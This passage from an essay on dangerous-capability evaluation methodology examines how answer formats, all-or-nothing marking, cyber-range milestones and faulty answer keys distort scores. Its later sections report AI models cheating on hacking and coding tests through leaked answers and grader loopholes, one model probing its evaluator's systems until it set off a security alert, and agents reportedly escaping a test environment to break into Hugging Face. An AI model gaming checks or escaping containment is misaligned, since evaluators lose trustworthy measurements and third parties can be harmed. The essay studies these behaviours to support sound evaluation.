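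Cloze scoring also doesn't let the model reason before answering. That probably contributed to its pi of 0.07 on MATH, where most problems have to be worked out. Cloze scoring may do better on factual biology questions, but the MATH result is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of free-response ability.

Cloze scoring is more useful for checking whether a model lacks particular knowledge. Filtering dual-use biology out of the training text lowered the cloze score of O'Brien and colleagues' model from 36.34% to 24.44% with the strong filter and 26.77% with the weak one. Random choice would score 25%. The same filtered models scored around 40% on the full multiple-choice test, so cloze scoring seems to remove much of the help the options give. It may also be too crude to detect the little that the models still know.

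### Choosing biological software

Few dangerous-capability tests pose the same questions both with and without answer options. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) did so with 61 questions about which specialised program suits a biological design task. Of these, 32 were about a program's function in isolation and 29 described a scenario with some potential for harm. Seven models answered every question three times in each format, with access to web search.

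Models chose from a list of 53 program names without descriptions in the multiple-choice version and had to name a program themselves in the open version. On the questions without a scenario, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven scored only marginally lower without it. Scores on the scenario questions were also generally higher with the list.

A small gap makes sense here because a blind guess among 53 options succeeds only about 2% of the time when only one program is right. The models could also search for candidates themselves, which makes a ready-made list less useful.

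However, in the open version, Lee and colleagues also gave credit for suitable programs that were not on the list of 53. This wider key makes the open version easier, so the measured gap may understate how much the options help. The test also has only 32 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Several models declined questions, or a content filter blocked them, and each such case counted as a failure. This happened much more often on the scenario questions, so the difference in refusals would look like a difference in ability. A refusal does not support an inability argument, because the model may still have the knowledge. Lee and colleagues even saw one model invite the user to restate a refused request in harmless terms.

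In a separate part of the study, models had to run two biological programs, and Lee and colleagues used rule-based checks to decide whether the models succeeded. A jury of three model graders provided only supplementary information, so a year after RAND's first rubric grader, its researchers still preferred a fixed check where one was possible.

### ProtocolQA as a short-answer test

For the safety tests described in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a set by the research organisation FutureHouse, into short-answer questions. In each one, the model is given a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, along with a description of the failed result, and has to explain how to fix it. OpenAI calls this version harder and more realistic than the original.

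Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same short-answer questions as the models. Their consensus score was 54%, and every model OpenAI tested scored lower. Using the same format makes this comparison fairer than one between a model's free responses and human multiple-choice scores. But the card gives no multiple-choice scores for these 108 questions, so readers can't calculate how much removing the answer options changed the scores.

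The same card shows how much the comparison with experts can depend on the test. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about biological threats, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, slightly above the experts' consensus of 80%. On virology troubleshooting questions, all models beat the median expert's 22.1%. These tests cover different material and use different expert baselines, so the format is only one possible explanation for the difference.

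OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a category in its safety policy that requires extra safeguards, and describes the model's test results as a lower bound on what it might do. OpenAI did not use the ProtocolQA result to argue that the model is incapable.

Writing short-answer questions from the start avoids the problems of conversion. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench contains 156 short-answer questions based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. Experts reviewed the questions independently, and the procedures are not available online. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, also uses open-ended questions graded with rubrics alongside its multiple-response items.

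### News chatbots lose points but keep their ranking

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though on a harmless subject. The study tested six chatbots with web search on details from that day's BBC News reports, such as a figure, a place or a quotation. Most of the study used five-option questions. To check the effect of the format, the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without options, which gave 850 pairs of answers.

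The chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with answer options and between 70.2% and 71.1% of the time without them, depending on which of three model graders marked the responses. The graders agreed on 805 of the 850 responses, so marking errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 16 or 17 points. Blind guessing would explain about six of those points.

The gap was widest for the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, at 22 points. It was 13 points for Grok 4 and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered a smaller set of questions. But the six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever grader marked the responses.

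This is consistent with the changed rankings that Chandak and colleagues found. Suzgun and colleagues compared only six systems of very different ability, with multiple-choice scores ranging from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main part of the study. A format has to favour one system heavily to reverse gaps of that size, while a modest advantage can change the order of 17 models if some have similar scores. The news questions also all depended on the same skill, finding the right report. Multiple choice may therefore be good enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but less reliable for showing that a new model is no better than its closest rival.

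The news study also shows how much answer options can help a model that lacks the relevant information. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, models still chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing, even though the events had happened after the models' training data ended. Some questions asked about older background facts that the models could have known, but they must have made many of the correct choices by inferring which option was most plausible.

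### What a real user has

Removing the answer options makes a test more realistic, but also removing web search may make it less realistic, because a search gives the model candidate answers that it has to choose among.

Unlike multiple-choice options, search results are not guaranteed to include a correct answer, so a model has to verify what it finds instead of picking the best item on a list. In one news question, a Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, but English sources gave 10% to 12%, and chatbots that found those sources answered from them. Failing to find a suitable source, or relying on one with different details, accounted for 71.5% of all errors in the multiple-choice part of the study. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

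Access to documents can also make up for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues based their 1,000 new biology questions on abstracts of scientific papers and tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models did well with the abstract, although they had read little about the subject in training. A low score without documents is therefore weak evidence that such a model could not help someone who can search. But O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model, so the model may contribute little.

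For most purposes, an open question with search available, as in the open version of RAND's test, most closely matches real use. But the match depends on the user asking a good question. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in each question to make its premise subtly false, models that had scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored 19% to 70%. Untrained users are likely to make such mistakes, which experts usually remove when they write test questions.

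## What does all-or-nothing marking hide?

A model gets credit on a multiple-response item only if it selects exactly the set of true statements. This makes guessing almost useless, but it also meant that the model in the spinach example scored zero even though it knew two of the three causes. Long hacking exercises have the same problem when only the final result counts.

### Seven statements out of eight

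Eight statements allow 2⁸ = 256 selections, and only one earns the mark. Random guessing therefore scores 1/256, or about 0.4%, compared with 25% on a four-option question.

Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability *q* and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting all *n* statements in an item right is then *q*ⁿ. On items with eight statements, a model that judges 90% of statements correctly would score 0.9⁸ = 43%. It would make exactly one mistake on another 38% of items, so about two-thirds of its zeros would be for answers with seven of the eight statements right.

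The score also depends on how many statements each item has. The same model would score 66% with four statements and 35% with ten.

Real mistakes are probably not independent, because the statements in an item usually describe the same experiment. A model that is right about 90% of statements would score 90% if it misjudged either all the statements in an item or none of them, but only 20% if it never made more than one mistake per item. Readers therefore can't convert an exact-match score into a share of correct judgements unless the testers publish the individual judgements.

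Giving credit for each correct statement would reveal partly correct answers, but it would bring back the reward for guessing, since a model guessing at random would get about half the statements right. Testers could report both the all-or-nothing score and the per-statement score, so that readers can see how many of the failures were near misses.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known dangerous-capability test in this format is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

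In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on this 322-question version. The model scored 52.0%, but if every item had eight statements and mistakes were independent, a model would have to judge 92% of statements correctly to get that score.

Virologists averaged 22.1% when SecureBio gave them questions in the areas they considered their strongest. GPT-5.5 did better than every expert who took the test. The experts faced the same strict marking, so the format alone can't explain why the model did better.

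The format does exaggerate the size of the lead. Under the same assumptions, the average expert's score of 22.1% corresponds to judging 83% of statements correctly. The nine-point gap between 83% and 92% becomes a 30-point gap in test scores. More than doubling the average expert's score doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 knows more than twice as much virology, though it would be making fewer than half as many mistakes.

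Experts also score low in this format on easier material. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory methods and uses the same marking. Reflection AI reports that a score of 33% beats the median biologist, again on questions matched to each person's expertise. Biologists surely don't fail at two-thirds of their routine work, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the test's format and marking.

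Nobody knows what a perfect expert would score. The answer key for each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected. It also noticed a few cases in which AI systems consistently disagreed with the key. If an expert who was always right disagreed with the key on one statement in 50, exact-match marking would lower that expert's score to 85% on eight-statement items. With one disagreement in 20, the score would be 66%, and a model scoring 52% would already be close to the highest score possible through real knowledge.

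Scores from different versions of the test are also easy to confuse. Reflection AI used a July 2026 version with 279 questions and ran only the 107 that don't need an image. Its model Beam scored 52% on those, compared with 21.1% for experts. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on a different set of questions, so the matching scores don't show that the two models are equally good at virology.

Some zeros may also be refusals. Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on this test, but SecureBio did and saw none from GPT-5.5.

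### Pairs of questions marked as one

Testers can make multiple-choice questions stricter by joining them. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, Ivanov and Volkov (2025) showed models two questions at once and asked for the correct combination of answers. In a second version, the model chose from a list of 16 combined options, so a blind guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct instead of 1 in 4.

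Marking a pair as one lowers the score even if the pairing does not bother the model at all. A model that answers 85% of single questions correctly should get both right about 0.85² = 72% of the time. For WMDP-Bio, the biology questions discussed earlier, Ivanov and Volkov calculated the losses per individual question, which leaves this automatic drop out. The models still did worse. GPT-4o mini lost 31.6% of its original score, GPT-4o lost 8.5% and Mistral Large lost 1.2%. (One of the paper's charts gives smaller figures for the same losses, probably because it shows percentage points rather than shares of the original score.)

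The two effects compound. If the model that scored 85% on single questions lost as much accuracy as GPT-4o did, it would answer 78% of the individual questions correctly and get both right in about 60% of pairs.

Ivanov and Volkov used pairs of WMDP's chemistry questions only for training, so the experiment has no result for chemistry. Training on these pairs reduced GPT-4o mini's loss on the biology pairs from 31.6% to 23.7%, and GPT-4o's from 8.5% to 5.3%. Chemistry questions are unlikely to have taught the models much biology, so some of the original loss must have come from unfamiliarity with the format. Putting four worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference.

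Longer lists of options also lower scores, even when the extra options are absurd. Ivanov and Volkov added city names to the WMDP-Bio options, so a question about a body cavity might include Delhi and Kyoto as possible answers. Going from four options to ten lowered scores by 9% to 13% of their original value. The same effect may lower scores on items with up to ten statements, since a model has to consider all of them. But the models tested date from 2024, and Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to be less affected, so the figures are a poor guide to how much current systems' scores would drop.

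### Thirty-two steps in a row

All-or-nothing marking lowers scores more on long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, each step has the same chance of success, failures are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. A model that is 98% reliable at each step would finish 52% of the time (0.98³²), and one that is 95% reliable would finish 19% of the time.

| Reliability per step | Finishes all 32 steps | Average steps before the first failure | Finishes if someone can repair one failed step |
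|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 16% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 52% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 87% |

If a test counts only completed attacks, a developer can miss a lot of progress. A model that is 90% reliable per step gets more than twice as far as one that is 80% reliable. But the better model would still have about a 70% chance of never finishing in ten attempts, so the developer would probably record zero for both. Improving from 90% to 98% would then raise the completion rate from 3% to 52%, which would look like a sudden leap. An inability argument that rests on a completion rate of zero could become outdated within one or two model generations, without warning in the earlier scores.

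### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated network for practising attacks (a cyber range), to measure progress on a task of this length. According to The Decoder, it has around 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without passwords or other credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database.

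AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the score as the share of steps completed. While they work, the models learn only whether they have finished the whole attack, so scoring each step makes the results more informative without helping the models.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. No model finished, so marking by completion alone would have given all seven zero. The milestones still showed progress, with the average rising from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 under the same token limit.

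Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, completing it in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps with a larger token budget than in the earlier comparison. The two models scored 69% and 50% when marked by milestones, but 30% and 0% when marked by completion. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 finished three.

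If all steps were equally hard, a model averaging 22 steps would finish about 46% of the time, and one averaging 16 would finish about 21%. Both models finished less often than this. A few difficult steps near the end would produce this pattern, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure the difference is real.

The steps take different amounts of work. The best run by any of the seven earlier models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates that an expert would need about 6 hours to get that far and 14 hours for the whole attack, which puts the run at 43%. AISI's later estimate for the whole attack is 20 hours. Counting every step equally made the model look closer to finishing than it was.

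A difficult step can also hide a model's ability on later steps. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Meta avoids this problem by supplying the result of any step the model fails.

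Milestone scoring also depends on the designers knowing which route an attacker will take. A model that skips four expected steps by finding an unexpected weakness may lose credit for those steps, while one that follows the planned route earns points even if it never gets near the database. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run.

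Checking only the final result works whichever route a model takes, but it doesn't show how close a failed model came. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and its completion score would be zero whether the first defence or the last one stopped it.

### Can the user repair the missing part?

Strict marking is right when every part has to work and nobody is likely to fix a part that doesn't. Reflection AI used a DNA-design exercise of this kind, in which a model divides a sequence into fragments that a laboratory could rejoin. A program applies four checks, and a design must pass all of them. Beam failed five of its 28 completed attempts. One was a refusal, and in the other four the fragments lacked valid overlaps, the matching ends that let neighbouring pieces join. Giving such a design 75% for passing three checks would suggest that it nearly works, even though the pieces would not join.

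A user who understood the problem could redo the overlaps, though, and the model would still have saved them most of the work. As the last column of the table shows, if a model is 95% reliable at each of 32 steps, a person who can repair one failed step raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%. One repair helps much less with a less reliable model, because several steps are likely to fail.

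To use a partly correct answer, the user first has to notice which part is wrong. An experienced virologist who receives seven correct judgements and one false one may spot the mistake, while a novice may follow all eight and lose weeks to a failed experiment. Exact-match marking therefore comes closer to what a novice working alone could achieve, and understates the answer's value to an expert. On the cyber ranges, someone who only wants to steal passwords may not need the later steps of the attack.

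Partial answers matter even when a model refuses. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at another DNA-design task, but typically still submitted a partially correct answer. All-or-nothing marking would have treated these refusals as giving the user nothing. SecureBio's experts also saw useful details slip through in open-ended conversations with the model.

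Reflection AI tried a compromise in a study where people without a scientific education wrote plans for a hazardous laboratory procedure. An expert marked each plan against 14 indicators, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan progressed through the required stages in order. If the indicators had equal weight, a plan that met 13 of them but failed at the first stage could still score about 74%. All-or-nothing marking would give it zero. Which score is more accurate depends on whether the person using the plan could supply the missing stage.

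## What happens when the answer key is wrong, too narrow or too easily satisfied?

Answer keys contain errors, omit valid answers and accept work that should fail. The examples so far have mostly left out these problems. How much they distort a score depends on how capable the model is.

### The arithmetic of misgrading

Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share *p* of the items in a test. The grader rejects a share *r* of its correct responses and accepts a share *a* of its failures. The model's expected score *S* is then

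*S* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

The table uses a false-rejection rate of 15% and a false-acceptance rate of 2%.

| True success | Score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | +2.0 |
| 10% | 10.3% | +0.3 |
| 50% | 43.5% | −6.5 |
| 90% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
| 100% | 85.0% | −15.0 |

The weak model in the second row loses 1.5 points to false rejections and gains 1.8 from false acceptances, so its score is almost right. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has far more correct responses that could be wrongly rejected, so a narrow key understates ability most in the strongest models. If a developer had set a danger threshold at 80%, the 90% model would score below it, and only a model with a true success rate of 94% or more would reach it.

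Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

*p* = (*S* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

The correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests is a special case of this formula, with no false rejections and a false-acceptance rate of 1/*m*.

The error rates depend on the model as well as the test. A model that finds unusual solutions will have more correct answers rejected, and one that looks for loopholes will have more wrong answers accepted. Testers therefore can't assume that rates estimated for one model apply to another.

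### Correct work marked wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because it found a loophole. A weaker model would probably have missed the loophole, so the false-rejection rate on items like this can rise with ability.

Anthropic describes a much larger effect on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research. Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the key contained more decimal places. The researcher also found ambiguous instructions and results that nobody could have reproduced exactly because they depended on chance. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

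The harness changed at the same time as the grading, so the answer key does not account for the whole 53-point rise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, put the underestimate from overly strict grading at 17%. Even if they mean percentage points, that is only about a third of the rise.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on long tasks, found a grading error that penalised models for following instructions. Several of its tasks asked the model to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude models that aimed for the stated score failed, while models that ignored it did better. An error like this can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet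 4.5.

Sometimes the grader checks for something the instructions never mention. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for it in one particular place, a model that writes a working script can fail.

A key can also go out of date. OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the web-browser section. They estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Because 13 tasks are 28% of the section, the estimate is right only if the agent would have passed all 13 had the sites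 not changed.

Wrongly marked failures are a particular problem for the inability argument. Anthropic warns that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, such as 100, the task is usually broken. It recommends that each task have a reference solution, which is a known answer that passes every check. Without one, a developer who reports a score of zero has not shown that any system could have scored higher. The key may still be too narrow, because the grader may accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones.

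### Failed work marked right

τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, shows how badly a careless check can inflate a score. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks. Its score of 38% is higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o. In the formula, the empty agent has a true success rate of zero and a false-acceptance rate of 38%.

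The flaws in software tests are usually harder to see, because the tests check only some of what correct code has to do. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software faults, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect repairs. Insufficient tests had put 24% of the top 50 places on the public leaderboard in the wrong order. On KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, Zhu and colleagues found that too narrow a range of checks inflated scores by about 31 points. SWE-Lancer, another programming test, did not properly separate agents from its checks, so an agent could score 100% without solving anything.

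Even a repair that works may not be good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed. Whether this matters for dangerous capability depends on the user, since an attacker needs working code and probably cares much less than a software team about whether it is easy to maintain.

The example closest to dangerous capability is CVE-Bench, in which agents try to exploit known flaws in web applications. One of its checks accepted a trace of an attack without confirming that the attack had worked, and Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5 points. When they closed a loophole in a different check, success rates fell by another 10%. Before these repairs, a model could have scored well without exploiting the flaws.

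Zhu and colleagues used such cases to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It requires outcome validity, meaning that a pass shows the task is done, and task validity, meaning that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability in question. When a τ-bench request is forbidden, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. But an agent can leave the database unchanged without understanding any ticket rules, so such requests lack task validity.

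The checklist recommends, among other things, keeping answers out of the agent's reach, writing a program that solves each task automatically, and investigating odd results, such as an agent failing only the easy tasks, which may be broken, or passing only the hard ones, where it may have found a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular tests, including a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. All ten had flaws in how their results were reported, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

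### How often models cheat

Some false acceptances happen because the model works around the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. A model can find information that reveals the answer, or pass the automatic check without doing the intended work.

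According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluator's intent is what matters, regardless of what the model understood. This standard makes sense for measurement, because a model that misunderstands the rules distorts the score as much as one that breaks them deliberately, but it would be too harsh for judging the model's honesty.

CAISI used an AI tool to search records of its earlier evaluations for cheating, and people confirmed each successful case. Cheating produced the successful solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, models used leaked solutions in 0.1% of runs and fooled the grader in 0.2%. Of the seven cases on SWE-bench Verified, five came from o4-mini and two from o3. On Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 succeeded by cheating. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common, and every model in the Cybench analysis made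 some.

A later audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found far more cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked each run. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The models solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately, and some individual scores were up to five times too high.

Cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs in Kouremetis's study, about 50 times the rate CAISI found on Cybench using the same measure. Newer models and different test conditions may explain part of the gap. If cheated passes count as failures, 73.9% of runs failed, and the false-acceptance rate was 0.154/0.739, or about 21%, ten times the rate in the worked example. But the corrected score of 26.1% is probably too low, since a model that took a shortcut might also have solved the task properly.

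Telling models not to cheat helps only partly. The strictest warning reduced Kouremetis's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and a warning increased cheating in four models.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat on some of its hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so they don't show that AISI's published capability results are wrong. AISI reads the transcripts behind those results and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated them.

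The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. AISI saw no clear trend across developers and thinks training methods have a large influence. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models versions of common tests that were impossible to pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

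Models can differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Among other things, the tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

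These rates come from everyday work, so we can't use them directly in the formula for a hacking test. But they show that *a* can differ enough between models to spoil a comparison. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of a test's tasks properly, but one cheats successfully on 1% of the remaining tasks and the other on 50%. With no other grading errors, they would score 40.6% and 70% despite being equally capable. A developer who compared a new model's score with the second model's 70% could argue that the new model adds little danger.

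### Does cheating on a hacking test show hacking skill?

Real attackers don't have to follow a test's rules, so a model that breaks into a system by a prohibited route has still broken in. Kirgis and colleagues discuss this as the "a win is a win" objection, the view that an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of capability.

They reply that a test is meant to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the model would still succeed if the conditions changed slightly. A published solution to a hacking puzzle helps only with that puzzle, and there is no such solution online for a company's private network. A model that passes by finding the answer has shown that it can search, which may be useful to an attacker but is much less alarming than being able to break in.

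CAISI found that models sometimes cheated on CVE-Bench by using a loophole to produce the required effect on the target computer instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Those passes don't measure skill at exploiting that flaw. They still matter because they show that the model could cause the effect, at least on a test computer with that loophole, and an attacker might only want the effect.

Cheating can also show more skill than the task required. In one of AISI's hacking evaluations, a setup error made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped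 a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A grader that recorded only a failed or disqualified attempt would leave out the best evidence of what those agents could do.

Testers should therefore remove cheated passes from the score and report separately what the model achieved by cheating. If a model failed its assigned exercise but broke into another system along the way, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks dangerous capabilities.

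### Checking the result or the route

CVE-Bench's grader checks for an end state, such as an effect on the target computer, not how the model produced it. This approach, like the completion scores on AISI's cyber ranges, gives credit for any successful route, but it can also give credit for cheating. Grading against a list of expected steps, such as AISI's milestones, blocks many shortcuts but rejects valid solutions that follow another path.

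Anthropic generally prefers checking what the agent produced, because agents regularly find good approaches that designers did not anticipate. It also recommends partial credit on tasks with several components. Zhu and colleagues suggest more thorough checks of the end state, in which the key lists every outcome a successful agent could reach and the grader also looks for changes the task did not require. A repair that fixes the fault but damages unrelated files would then fail. But even a complete check of the end state can't show whether the model copied its solution, because copied work may be identical to honest work.

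Zero Energy is an AISI network with no planted way in, so nobody had a route to write down and the answer key could only be the end state. Earlier AISI networks were chains of attack steps that its experts had arranged in advance. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers of Zero Energy instead modelled likely threats and had the network's security design reviewed.

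AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models that broke in found attack paths that AISI staff had not put there. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would be plausible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but not with one near GPT-5.6 Sol's result of zero.

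A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which put them closer to their goal than AISI had intended. The break-ins were real, but the success rate from the planned starting point could be lower. The network also had no active defenders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, but that is appropriate for measuring what a model can do.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would have been hard to interpret, because AISI had planted no route and so had no reference solution to prove that anyone could break in. A score of zero could have meant that the model was too weak or that the task was impossible. The later successes make the second explanation much less likely, although they prove only that the network can be broken into with the extra access.

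### When the model knows more than the authors of the key

Experts write the answer key, so testers normally treat a disagreement as the model's mistake. This becomes less reasonable as models improve. With the error rates from the worked example, the share of marked failures that are actually correct responses changes like this:

| True success | Responses marked wrong | Share of these that are correct |
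|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.7% | 2% |
| 50% | 56.5% | 13% |
| 90% | 23.3% | 58% |

A tester who blames every failure on the model would be right about nearly all the weak model's failures but wrong about most of the strong model's. The calculation can't settle whether the model caused a particular disputed failure, because it assumes the model's true success rate, which the test is supposed to measure.

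Comparing several models can show which tasks may have faulty answer keys. Kirgis and colleagues searched for tasks that stronger agents failed relatively more often than weaker ones. Ability should make success more likely, so this pattern suggests a faulty key. SecureBio found a similar clue when several AI systems consistently disagreed with its virology key on a few questions.

Neither pattern proves that the answer key is wrong. Models with broad knowledge could also miss a good question about an exception to a widely taught rule. Models learn from much of the same text, so five of them may agree because they all learned the same mistake. Counting them as five independent experts would give their agreement too much weight.

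Hacking tests have an advantage here because testers can inspect a network to see whether an agent has broken in, even if they didn't know the attack was possible. In biology, the equivalent check is a laboratory experiment, which takes time and may be too dangerous. Test designers usually have to rely on expert consensus instead, even if the model's answer is correct and the experts don't know it.

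One way testers can still improve the review is to show new experts the model's answer and the key's, with evidence for each, without saying which is which. The experts would then have to judge the evidence instead of defending a colleague's answer. If they can't agree, the testers could leave the item out of the main score and publish the range of scores that the disputed items allow. For example, if a model scores 80% on 100 items and experts can't resolve ten of its marked failures, its true score could be between 80% and 90%, provided the other marks are right.

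### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of a model's attempt, including its commands, the replies it received and any reasoning it wrote. Readers can use it to find out whether a model marked as failing made a real mistake, met a broken tool or solved the task in an unexpected way. They can also find out whether a model that passed had cheated.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks in τ-bench, using the records of 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time overall, and for tasks that were unusually hard for stronger agents. They used what they found to write instructions for two AI judges. The judges saw the full task instructions, the transcript, the agent's submission and the reference answer, but not the original mark, and decided whether the submission deserved a pass. The researchers then checked each flagged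 task themselves.

A review of 50 agent tasks found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

The researchers report a strict measure, the chance that an agent passes a task in all five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after they removed the flawed tasks. Because 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed, the average on those tasks must have been only about 1.6%.

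Part of the increase is automatic, because the researchers started from tasks that agents had failed, and removing low-scoring tasks always raises an average. The manual check justifies removing them. The 40.0% also applies only to the 25 remaining tasks, so it does not measure how often the agents would have passed the other 25 with a correct key.

Zhu and colleagues had found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the same airline test. So the test gave credit to an agent with no ability and sometimes denied it to capable agents. The overall score could not have revealed either problem.

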